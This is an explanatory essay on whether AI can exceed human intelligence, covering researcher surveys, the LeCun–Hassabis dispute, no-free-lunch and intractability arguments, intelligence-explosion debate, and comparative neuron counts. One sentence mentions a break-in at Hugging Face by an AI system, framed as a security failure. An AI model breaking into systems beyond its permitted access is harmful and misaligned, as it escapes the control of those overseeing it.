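In the AAAI report's survey of 475 people, 76 percent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About 20 percent of those surveyed were students, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 percent worked in corporate research and 53 percent were in North America. The question covered every current approach, including reinforcement learning, and respondents had to decide for themselves how much a method could change and still be current.

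The 76 percent may also describe fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent those on robots. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* presents the result as three-quarters of all 475. It also quotes Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, as saying that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense had plateaued". He said this in 2025, before the models of 2026, and Transformer now finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

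Many respondents thought AI systems were missing symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. Francesca Rossi, who led the report, also favours combining neural networks with structured reasoning. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, she criticises deep learning for capturing patterns rather than concepts.

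A newer survey found less doubt about current methods. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Of these, 52.4 percent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 percent said current methods might be enough and 19.4 percent said they are enough. Only 3.9 percent thought AGI impossible. The difference from 2025 may reflect a change of mind, but the questions and the people were different, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten points even if it is random. Some answers are also hard to reconcile, since more people said that AGI already exists (22.3 percent) than said that current methods are enough to build it.

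Researchers' answers seem to be related to what they work on. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) found that those who aim to create intelligent systems were more likely to call language models intelligent. These researchers may know the systems better or have more reason to believe in them.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, claims that even the head of OpenAI now shares this view. He quotes Altman as betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Altman said less than the headline claims. One can expect a better architecture without thinking that the present one will fail, and Altman suggested using AI to help find it.

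### How long a new idea might take

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI could be near even if it needs a new idea. The post uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. Under this rule, a situation that has lasted t years has a t/(t + x) chance of lasting at least x more. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that an equally important advance takes more than three further years is 9/12, or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance that it comes sooner. An advance as important as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, has a 25 percent chance of coming within about five years.

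The rule uses no knowledge of AI beyond two dates, so the percentages are very rough. It also assumes that the next big advance will be enough to reach AGI. But it does show that "scale is not sufficient" and "AGI is decades away" are separate claims.

### What would prove them right

Several of these researchers now have their own companies. LeCun's AMI Labs aims to build world models that predict the effects of actions, eventually including abstract ones such as launching a product in a new market. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning. Chollet co-founded Ndea, which works on systems that write small programs to explain the examples they are given. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has disclosed little about its methods. Large companies are exploring these ideas too. Google DeepMind is also developing world models, though they generate detailed scenes of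 the kind LeCun thinks unnecessary.

A convincing success would be an assistant that started an unfamiliar job, became as good as a human recruit within a few weeks, and kept its other skills without being rebuilt. If an ordinary language model managed this first, only because it was larger, the second view would have been wrong about what was missing. A company might add continuous learning to a very large language model, and both sides could then claim the result. Researchers would have to test the model without continuous learning, test a smaller version with it, and see which change reduced performance more.

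Scaling laws allow a more precise test of this view. In the Pythia models, ten times as many parameters cut the predicted error by about a fifth. If a new design cut the error by a fifth at every size, competitors could match it by using ten times as many parameters. A design that doubled the exponent in the formula, from 0.1 to 0.2, would be much harder to match, because each tenfold increase in parameters would cut the error by 37 percent and the design's lead would widen with size. That result would support the second view most strongly, but it would also give developers more reason to build very large models.

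## The third view: "smarter than humans" is impossible or unclear

Supporters of scale and supporters of better design both assume that "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning and that a machine could fit the description. People who hold the third view doubt one of these assumptions. Some say that intelligence is not a single quantity, so there is no human level to pass. Others say that there is a human level but machines cannot reach it. The first claim still allows for machines that outdo people at everything people do, while the second, if true, would rule them out.

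### Specialists with blind spots

Yann LeCun made the first claim in December 2025, when he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people use the term for human intelligence, which is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave the example of chess, saying that people don't have the memory to follow the many branching lines of moves needed to play it well.

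LeCun thinks people believe their intelligence is general because they judge themselves only on problems they can think of. Sullivan, in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes him as saying that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" and that many mathematical arguments support this. For example, there are about 10^30 possible pictures made of 100 black or white dots. A rule sorts these pictures into two piles, and most of the possible rules follow no pattern. Learning such a rule requires memorising the right pile for each picture, and no brain can store 10^30 answers. People can learn rules like "more black than white" or "looks like a face", but these are a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

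Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he means able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and argued that it could carry out any computation. Hassabis regards brains and today's large models as approximations of this machine. As for chess, he finds it amazing that people invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

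A home computer from 1985 is also general in Turing's sense, given enough memory and time, so that kind of generality can't explain why a person can learn law and the computer can't. LeCun's reply, as Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'* summarises it, was about efficiency. The invention of chess is better evidence for Hassabis's view, because people invented it with limited brains.

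Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about machines than about the term "AGI". In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. One test he suggests is to train an AI on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says today's systems would clearly fail. LeCun co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which rejects AGI as a goal and instead proposes an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they can do, and can also do things they can't. That is at least as ambitious as Hassabis's goal. LeCun's point about specialisation applies to both brains and machines, so it sets no limit on machines in particular.

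### No free lunch

When Hassabis accepted that finite systems must specialise, he was conceding the no-free-lunch theorem, which sceptics often cite against general intelligence. If you average over every possible problem and count each one equally, no method does better than any other, including guessing. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists one version of the theorem for learning from labelled examples and another for optimisation, the search for the best of many options.

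Suppose you see two flips of a coin and have to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. Always predicting a repeat of the second flip is right in four of them (HHH, HTT, THH and TTT), and always predicting the opposite is right in the other four. Every other rule is also right in four, because each pair of opening flips is followed once by heads and once by tails.

But suppose a coin has come up heads a thousand times in a row. If all sequences are equally likely, the next flip is still 50–50. With a real coin, people would bet on heads, because a run like that almost certainly means a trick coin. The theorem gives equal weight to orderly and chaotic worlds, even though ours is fairly orderly.

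In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses coins to show how one method can be more general than another without being universal. The narrowest method always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from what it has seen. After M heads and N tails, it sets the chance of heads at

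(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip. With a few hundred flips, it does about as well as the narrow method on the 73 percent coin, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. But it ignores the order of the flips, so if heads and tails alternate, it keeps predicting about 50 percent, while a person soon spots the pattern. A person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than a fixed guess. When the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn, the more general methods lose very little.

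The theorem shows that no system can be best at every conceivable problem, and that "general" only makes sense relative to some range of problems, but it doesn't show that people are near the best possible performance on real-world problems. If it ruled out a machine that beats people on all real tasks, it would also rule out a person who beats Laplace's rule on real sequences.

### Bodies, settings and cultures

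François Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind.

Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight limbs, because it is born ready to control grasping hands and eyes in a moving head. He also wrote that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, though he admitted that such evidence is scarce. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not make the whole factory more productive.

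Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its setting, but points out that we can't infer from this how much it needs. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. People learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, though they did not evolve to do either. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days, without using any of the long tradition that human players learn from.

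Go is a favourable case because its rules completely describe the game's world, whereas a program can't learn medicine by playing against itself. Language models fit Chollet's account better, since they depend on human culture for nearly everything they know. But they absorb it by reading, without a body or a childhood, so even if a mind needs a culture, it may not need to grow up in one.

Yudkowsky usually responds to arguments of this kind by asking why they don't also rule out humans. Chimpanzees have bodies, surroundings and companions too, but only humans, a related species, have built rockets. Judging how much of that gap culture explains requires evidence on human evolution.

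In his essay, Chollet accepted that civilisation might eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single person's. He denied only that one of them could then outpace civilisation on its own. Yudkowsky answers that large groups combine their abilities poorly. Garry Kasparov, for example, won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four strong players. But a single chess game is weak evidence about a whole civilisation.

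### Comparing without a ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, repeated the first claim in 2026, just after Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI had reached the singularity, the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes their reply that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Like Moravec, they point out that AI's abilities are uneven. They argue that because AI talks as people do, people imagine a mind that is catching up with theirs. They think this is why some people saw the break-in at Hugging Face as an awakening, when it was a security failure at OpenAI. But it could have been a security failure and still have required considerable skill from the system.

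A single scale of intelligence suits people better than machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so one score captures a good deal about their abilities. It cannot do that for a machine like the chess computer Deep Blue, which makes "human level" hard to define. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He still finds them unable to learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same model fulfils a forecast of AGI.

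However, we can compare things without a scale. Suppose one hospital has better results in heart surgery and another in treating strokes. Which is better depends on how much weight you give each specialty. If a third hospital has better results than both in every department, it is the best of the three whatever the weights. Similarly, an AI that beat the best humans at every task people care about would be superhuman, even if nobody had defined intelligence.

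No present system does that, so Riemer and Peter's description fits today's AI. But the lack of a single ranking of intelligence is no reason to think that AI's remaining gaps will persist. Human brains and existing models both have uneven abilities, and the argument doesn't show that either is impossible. It does suggest that forecasters should name the tasks they mean. A machine that outdid people at research and persuasion would be very important even if it couldn't do other things people can, such as fold a shirt.

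### Systems too complex to model

The second claim, that machines cannot reach human level, needs a stronger kind of argument. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, offered one in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In outline, it runs:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. To give a computer this capacity, engineers would need a mathematical model of that system.
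3. Nobody can build an adequate model of such a system, because it keeps changing and responds to surroundings that also change. Data from its past are therefore a poor guide to its future.
4. So no computer will have human intelligence.

The third step is somewhat persuasive. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while weather forecasts lose most of their value within a couple of weeks, and a person's life is harder to predict than the weather. Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't rule out human brains, because a brain doesn't need a model of itself to work.

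The second step is the weak point. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. Hassabis points out that an average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, too many to check one by one. DeepMind's AlphaFold can still predict the shapes of proteins because it learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes are plausible. A protein is much simpler than a brain, but the example shows that a program can give useful answers about a system without simulating all of it.

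Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, because each remark in a conversation changes what can sensibly come next. ChatGPT appeared a few months after their book. Machines now handle much more of conversation than one would expect from their argument, though they can reply that ChatGPT has not fully mastered it. The argument is stronger against the possibility of perfectly copying a particular person than against the possibility of building a machine that does the same work equally well.

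### A proof about learning from people

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) concedes that human thought is a form of computation, and even that a computer might run it quickly. But it argues that nobody can find the right program by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the task is intractable, meaning that the work grows explosively with the size of the problem. For instance, if every extra bit of information doubles the work, a problem of 10 bits takes about a thousand steps and one of 100 bits takes about 10^30.

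The proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her only constraint is a limit on the size of the finished program, and the standard she has to meet is very low:

chance of a human-like response ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

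Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. The last term, ε(n), is a small margin that must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like. Picking at random would succeed 1 percent of the time, so with n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeded 1.01 percent of the time would be good enough. Ingenia's method also has to produce such a program only occasionally.

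The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. A fast solution to it would give fast solutions to a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.
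3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method that met her standard.
4. Feed it the puzzle, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". Run it several times and check the resulting programs on new examples.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is no perfect program.
6. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts step 2. So she cannot have such a method.

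Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in easy tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of other situations. They add that engineers cannot avoid the problem by modelling one ability at a time, because anyone who could quickly build and combine the parts could quickly build the whole.

### The structure that the proof leaves out

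Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 4 above. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour. The puzzle's strings can follow any pattern a computer can generate quickly, including patterns scrambled as if by encryption. Human behaviour has far more structure; for example, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess. So a method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction.

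If we require Ingenia's method to work on any data, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some easily computed rules are impossible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The no-free-lunch theorem has the same limitation as an argument about AI. Both results cover arbitrary problems, and neither establishes how hard people's actual problems are.

Guerzhoy shows the error by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of human behaviour. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell whether a picture is lighter or darker than mid-grey.

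The argument would also seem to imply that children can't learn human behaviour, though they learn much of it from the people around them. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with an evolved brain that suits the task. But AI systems also have built-in leanings, called inductive biases, and Guerzhoy argues that a sound proof would have to take them into account. A sound proof would also need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. It could focus on things people do that no one could learn to predict, such as writing messages in an unbreakable code, but failing to predict those would be weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

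Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning to behave like a human is infeasible, not that it is feasible. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed. But it cites Guerzhoy on this point, so it is not an independent check.

Van Rooij and colleagues also treat "human-like" and "human-level" systems as if one proof covered both. Ingenia's program has to respond as people do, whereas AlphaGo Zero became better than people at Go without studying their games. Even if repaired, the proof would apply only to machines that learn to imitate people, and not to a program that learned physics from experimental results without examples of what physicists do.

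## What separates human brains from other brains

A chimpanzee raised in a human home never develops the abilities of a human adult, so the human brain must differ in some way. Supporters of scale think the difference is mainly size, but elephant brains weigh two to three times as much as human brains, and the brains of several whale species weigh four to six times as much. Either size matters less than these supporters think, or weight is a poor way to measure it. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose group produced the estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, argues that researchers should count neurons instead of weighing brains.

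### Counting neurons in soup

For decades, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel recalls in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* that when she asked colleagues where the number came from, everybody assumed somebody else had done the counting. The usual method, stereology, estimates the total from samples of thin slices. Neurons are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others, so a poor choice of slices can make the estimate very wrong.

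Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published an alternative in 2005, the isotropic fractionator. It works as follows:

1. Cut a preserved brain into its main parts and grind each one in detergent. The detergent breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole, and each cell has one nucleus.
2. Dye the nuclei and shake the liquid until they are evenly spread.
3. Count the nuclei in a few tiny drops under a microscope. If a ten-thousandth of a millilitre contains 100 nuclei, then 50 millilitres contain 50 million.
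4. Add an antibody that sticks only to the nuclei of neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei. If 40 percent of them carry the antibody, the 50 million cells include 20 million neurons.

The method destroys all information about how the neurons were connected, but the totals seem reliable. *All brains are made of this* reports that the totals are similar to those from stereology. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, describes the method as validated.

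### Why a primate brain holds more

In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel compares neuron counts from more than thirty species. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. The average neuron gets bigger as rodent brains get bigger, but stays about the same size in primates.

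A rodent brain as heavy as a human's, about 1.5 kilograms, would contain only 12 billion neurons. We can use the same rule to calculate how heavy a rodent brain would be if it had 86 billion. Since 35 is about 10^1.54, the weight grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.54:

1.5 kg × (86 / 12)^1.54 ≈ 31 kg

That is about four times the weight of a sperm whale's brain. The human brain, by contrast, has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its weight. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that its neurons are also split between the cortex and the rest of the brain in a way typical of primates.

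Counting neurons explains some differences in ability that brain weight doesn't. A cow's brain and a chimpanzee's both weigh about 400 grams, but the chimpanzee can do much more. An older explanation compared brain weight with body weight, and by that measure human brains are seven times larger than expected for a mammal of our size. But small capuchin monkeys also rank above gorillas by that measure, even though gorillas do better on tests of cognition.

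The architecture of primate brains changes somewhat as they get larger, so a "scaled-up primate brain" differs in more than its number of neurons. As a primate cortex grows, a smaller share of its neurons send fibres over long distances. Herculano-Houzel's group found that the number of such neurons grows as N^0.841, where N is the number of neurons in the cortex, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many long-distance ones. The fibres also have to reach further. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) reports that white matter, which consists of such fibres, takes up 9 percent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset and about 35 percent in humans.

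### Elephants, whales and birds

Herculano-Houzel suggested in the chapter that human abilities might depend simply on the total number of neurons, and predicted that no animal would have more than we do. That prediction soon failed when *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. However, 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* puts the number in the elephant's cortex at 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number, although the elephant's cortex has twice the volume.

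Since then, the theory has been about neurons in the cortex. This focus is reasonable given what the cortex does, but it came after an awkward result, so the theory needs to predict new cases correctly.

| | Brain weight | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 0.5 kg | 33 billion (predicted) | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | about 4.5 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
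| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Pilot whale | over 2 kg | no count | 37 billion, or about 3 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion (pallium) |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion (pallium) |

The pilot whale is the most serious challenge to the idea that the number of cortical neurons explains human intelligence. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used stereology to estimate that its cortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than that of any mammal studied until then, including humans. If the estimate is right, either pilot whales have mental powers that nobody has noticed, or the idea is wrong.

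Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, suspect that the high neuron counts reported for whales came from sampling too little tissue. An earlier team had used slices to estimate that a minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza's team dissolved half of a minke whale's brain and found a quarter as many. Their result is close to what they expected from hoofed mammals, the whales' nearest living relatives on land. In those animals, the cortex makes up two-thirds of the brain's weight but has only 15 percent of its neurons, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. The scaling rule for hoofed mammals predicts about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale.

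Nobody has yet dissolved a pilot whale's cortex to count its neurons. The minke count comes from one animal, and Herculano-Houzel, whose theory was at stake, co-wrote the study. Minkes are also baleen whales, while pilot whales belong to the dolphin family. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* reports that dolphins have more densely packed cortices than deep-diving toothed whales, so whales may not all follow one rule. Three billion neurons is more plausible than 37 billion, but the question isn't settled.

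Birds pose the opposite problem, because crows and parrots are intelligent despite their tiny brains. They have no layered cortex, but a region called the pallium does similar work. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that neurons in the pallium are packed extremely tightly. A macaw's pallium has slightly more neurons than a macaque monkey's cortex, which has about 1.7 billion, even though the macaw's brain is much smaller.

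This supports using neuron count rather than brain weight to compare intelligence. But the count may not be all that matters, since ravens have fewer of these neurons than macaques, yet birds of the crow family match or beat macaques on some tests. Short distances between neurons may make small brains faster, or the neurons may be better arranged.

### Extinct relatives

Neurons do not fossilise, so researchers estimate the brain sizes of extinct human relatives from their skulls and use the primate rule to calculate how many neurons they had. If the rule held for these species, *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* had 62 billion, and Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion.

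Neanderthal brains fall within the size range of living people's. If size were all that mattered, Neanderthals should have been about as capable as we are, and they may have been. They made birch-bark glue and stone tools that took planning, though archaeologists dispute claims that they painted caves in Spain. Modern humans replaced them around 40,000 years ago, but this does not show that modern humans were more intelligent, because larger groups or new diseases could also explain the replacement.

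People had brains of about the present size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote, so brain growth cannot explain those inventions.

Evidence from two small-brained species suggests the opposite. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, close to the size of a chimpanzee's. Excavators found stone tools in the same cave as its bones. Some researchers at first thought the skeleton was a modern human with a growth disorder, but most now accept it as a separate species. It is unclear how much skill the tools required. Kanzi, a captive bonobo, learned to strike sharp flakes from stones, so an ape-sized brain may be enough to make simple tools.

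*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. In 2023, Lee Berger's team claimed that it buried its dead, carved marks on cave walls and used fire. Many specialists say the evidence for burial is too weak and that others could have made the marks. If the team is right, a species with about a third of our neurons did things that most archaeologists had credited only to larger-brained humans, so the way a brain is organised must matter a great deal.

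### Brain size among living people

Carl Shulman's argument relied partly on the correlation between brain size and test scores. Cox and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.28 in about 29,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Squaring the correlation shows that brain volume statistically accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in test scores. Nave and colleagues (2019) studied 13,600 people, also from UK Biobank, using a single short reasoning test and adjusting for height and social background. They found a correlation of 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4 percent of the variation.

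Size could explain more of the gap between humans and apes than the 4 to 8 percent it explains of the differences among people. Everyone in these studies has a human brain, and most went through a human childhood and school. Similarly, height might predict little about who scores most among professional basketball players, although being tall helped all of them become professionals.

Within a species, a larger brain may not contain more neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* found no link between brain size and neuron count in 19 mice. But *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* found that guppies bred for larger brains had more neurons. Inherited change over generations may add neurons, while many of the differences in brain size between individuals have other causes.

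The number of cortical neurons varies widely between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies, and in each one some people had at least twice as many as others. But all the counts come from people who had died, and scanners can measure a living brain's volume but not count its neurons, so nobody knows whether people with more neurons do better on tests.

### One larger capacity

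Counting neurons does not explain what extra neurons let an animal do. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose an answer based on information capacity, which is how much information a brain can store, and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning, in a given time. They argue that humans inherited more of this general capacity than other animals, and that it is enough to produce language, mathematics, complex tools and other distinctively human abilities. They make no claim about differences between people.

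Their first prediction is that other animals will partly succeed at skills thought to be uniquely human. For example, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching, but only children aged three or four copied a three-stage solution. Macaques can learn to recognize nested patterns in a series of symbols with extra training. This evidence counts against theories that an ability appeared in humans from nothing. It is weaker evidence against the theory that a modest social or linguistic talent grew much stronger, because that theory also predicts partial success.

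The second prediction is that humans will do better even at simple tasks that have nothing to do with people or language. In one such task, the subject sees three objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent correct and monkeys 3,508, while children aged three to five needed about 203. In another experiment, people learned more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

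These differences are large, and a special talent for social life would not obviously produce them. But the children had heard language all their lives and were used to playing games that adults set up, which could make them faster learners whatever their inborn capacity. Practice also matters for apes. After a year of training, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five briefly shown numerals about as well as untrained people, though they did worse with six.

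The third prediction is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. A learner who can remember only three items may see A, B, A, but cannot notice that A, B, A, B repeats a pair. With room for a fourth item, the learner can find the rule and continue the series. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that searches for the shortest program that could produce a sequence. With fewer than four or five items, that program was generally no shorter than the sequence itself, so the model could only memorise the sequence.

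One study compared a bonobo and a child who grew up with similar language training. The bonobo understood the difference between putting water in the coke and putting coke in the water, so he could use word order. He struggled when he was told to give two foods to the same person. During nine months of testing, the average length of his utterances stayed at about 1.15 units of meaning, while the child's grew from 1.91 to 3.19. The bonobo seems to have been limited more by memory than by grammar, although a study of one ape and one child cannot establish that.

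Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem that a computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognise only simple patterns. It cannot, for instance, check that a series of As of any length is followed by equally many Bs. The theorem is a helpful illustration, but it does not separate humans from apes, because both have a fixed amount of memory and so must fail at this task once the series is long enough.

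The theory's biological side needs more work. Cantlon and Piantadosi link capacity to the density of neurons in the cortex, which they think explains why crows rival monkeys. But a mouse's cortex is denser than a human's, and human density is ordinary for a primate. The total number of cortical neurons fits humans better, though it does not fully explain the crows. Cantlon and Piantadosi also admit that capacity is hard to measure because it varies with the task. Unless researchers can measure capacity separately from performance, they risk inferring low capacity from poor performance and then using it to explain that same performance.

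### A special talent for social life or language

According to rival theories, humans have a particular new ability. The best-known experiment in their favour is by Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests measured physical skills, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others measured social skills, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

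On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and orangutans 59 percent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes 33 to 36 percent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved an unusual skill at learning from others and use it to acquire all their other skills.

This is a problem for the capacity theory, which seems to predict that children do better at both. Cantlon and Piantadosi repeat a claim that apes can do whatever children can until the age of about three, but the children in Herrmann's study were younger than that and already far ahead socially. Their better reply is that learning from others needs more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep pace with someone else. That is plausible, though it doesn't obviously apply to a simple task such as following a gaze.

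The experiment also favoured the children because the testers were human, as the primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected. An ape might follow another ape's cues better than a human's. The children had also spent two and a half years with adults who pointed things out to them, so we cannot tell how much of their social skill was inborn.

Other theories start from language. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his colleagues propose that humans gained the ability to join two items into a unit and then join that unit to something else. In "Wendy ate marshmallows", a speaker joins "ate" to "marshmallows" and then joins the result to "Wendy". In principle this can go on without end, but people get lost after about two levels of some kinds of nesting, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". Chomsky's supporters usually blame limited memory, but if memory is the limit, having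 more of it than an ape should also matter.

Cantlon and Piantadosi object more broadly to all such theories. Researchers who study language tend to think language made us human, while those who study social reasoning or tools favour their own subject. A special gift for grammar does little to explain why people are good at making tools, and a theory that adds a separate gift for every skill can fit any result. This objection is less damaging to Herrmann's version, because one early advantage in learning from others could spread to many skills.

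### Changed wiring

Schmidt and Polleux (2022), in *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, argue that brain size is not sufficient and that researchers have neglected how neurons connect. They point out that whales have larger brains than we do and that crows do well with small ones. This is a good argument against using brain weight to explain intelligence, but a weaker one against using neuron counts, which account for much of both cases.

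Their evidence about neurons themselves is stronger. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites. Human cortical neurons have more of these branches than a chimpanzee's, and up to 40 percent more synapses on each stretch of dendrite. Scans show that humans also have stronger connections between the areas that combine information from several senses. Human development is also slower. In chimpanzees, the number of synapses in the cortex peaks at three to five years and settles by the end of adolescence, while the human brain goes on removing synapses into a person's twenties.

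Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Of mice and men*, built computer models of pieces of mouse and human cortex from the recorded shapes of real neurons. The human cortex has only about 26,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with 138,000 in the mouse, but each neuron's dendrites are about twice as long. The human model had fewer neurons of the main type than the mouse model, yet about three times as many tightly connected groups. The largest group had 13 neurons in the human model and 10 in the mouse model. The difference arose because human dendrites branch more near the cell body, and enlarging the mouse neurons did not reproduce it.

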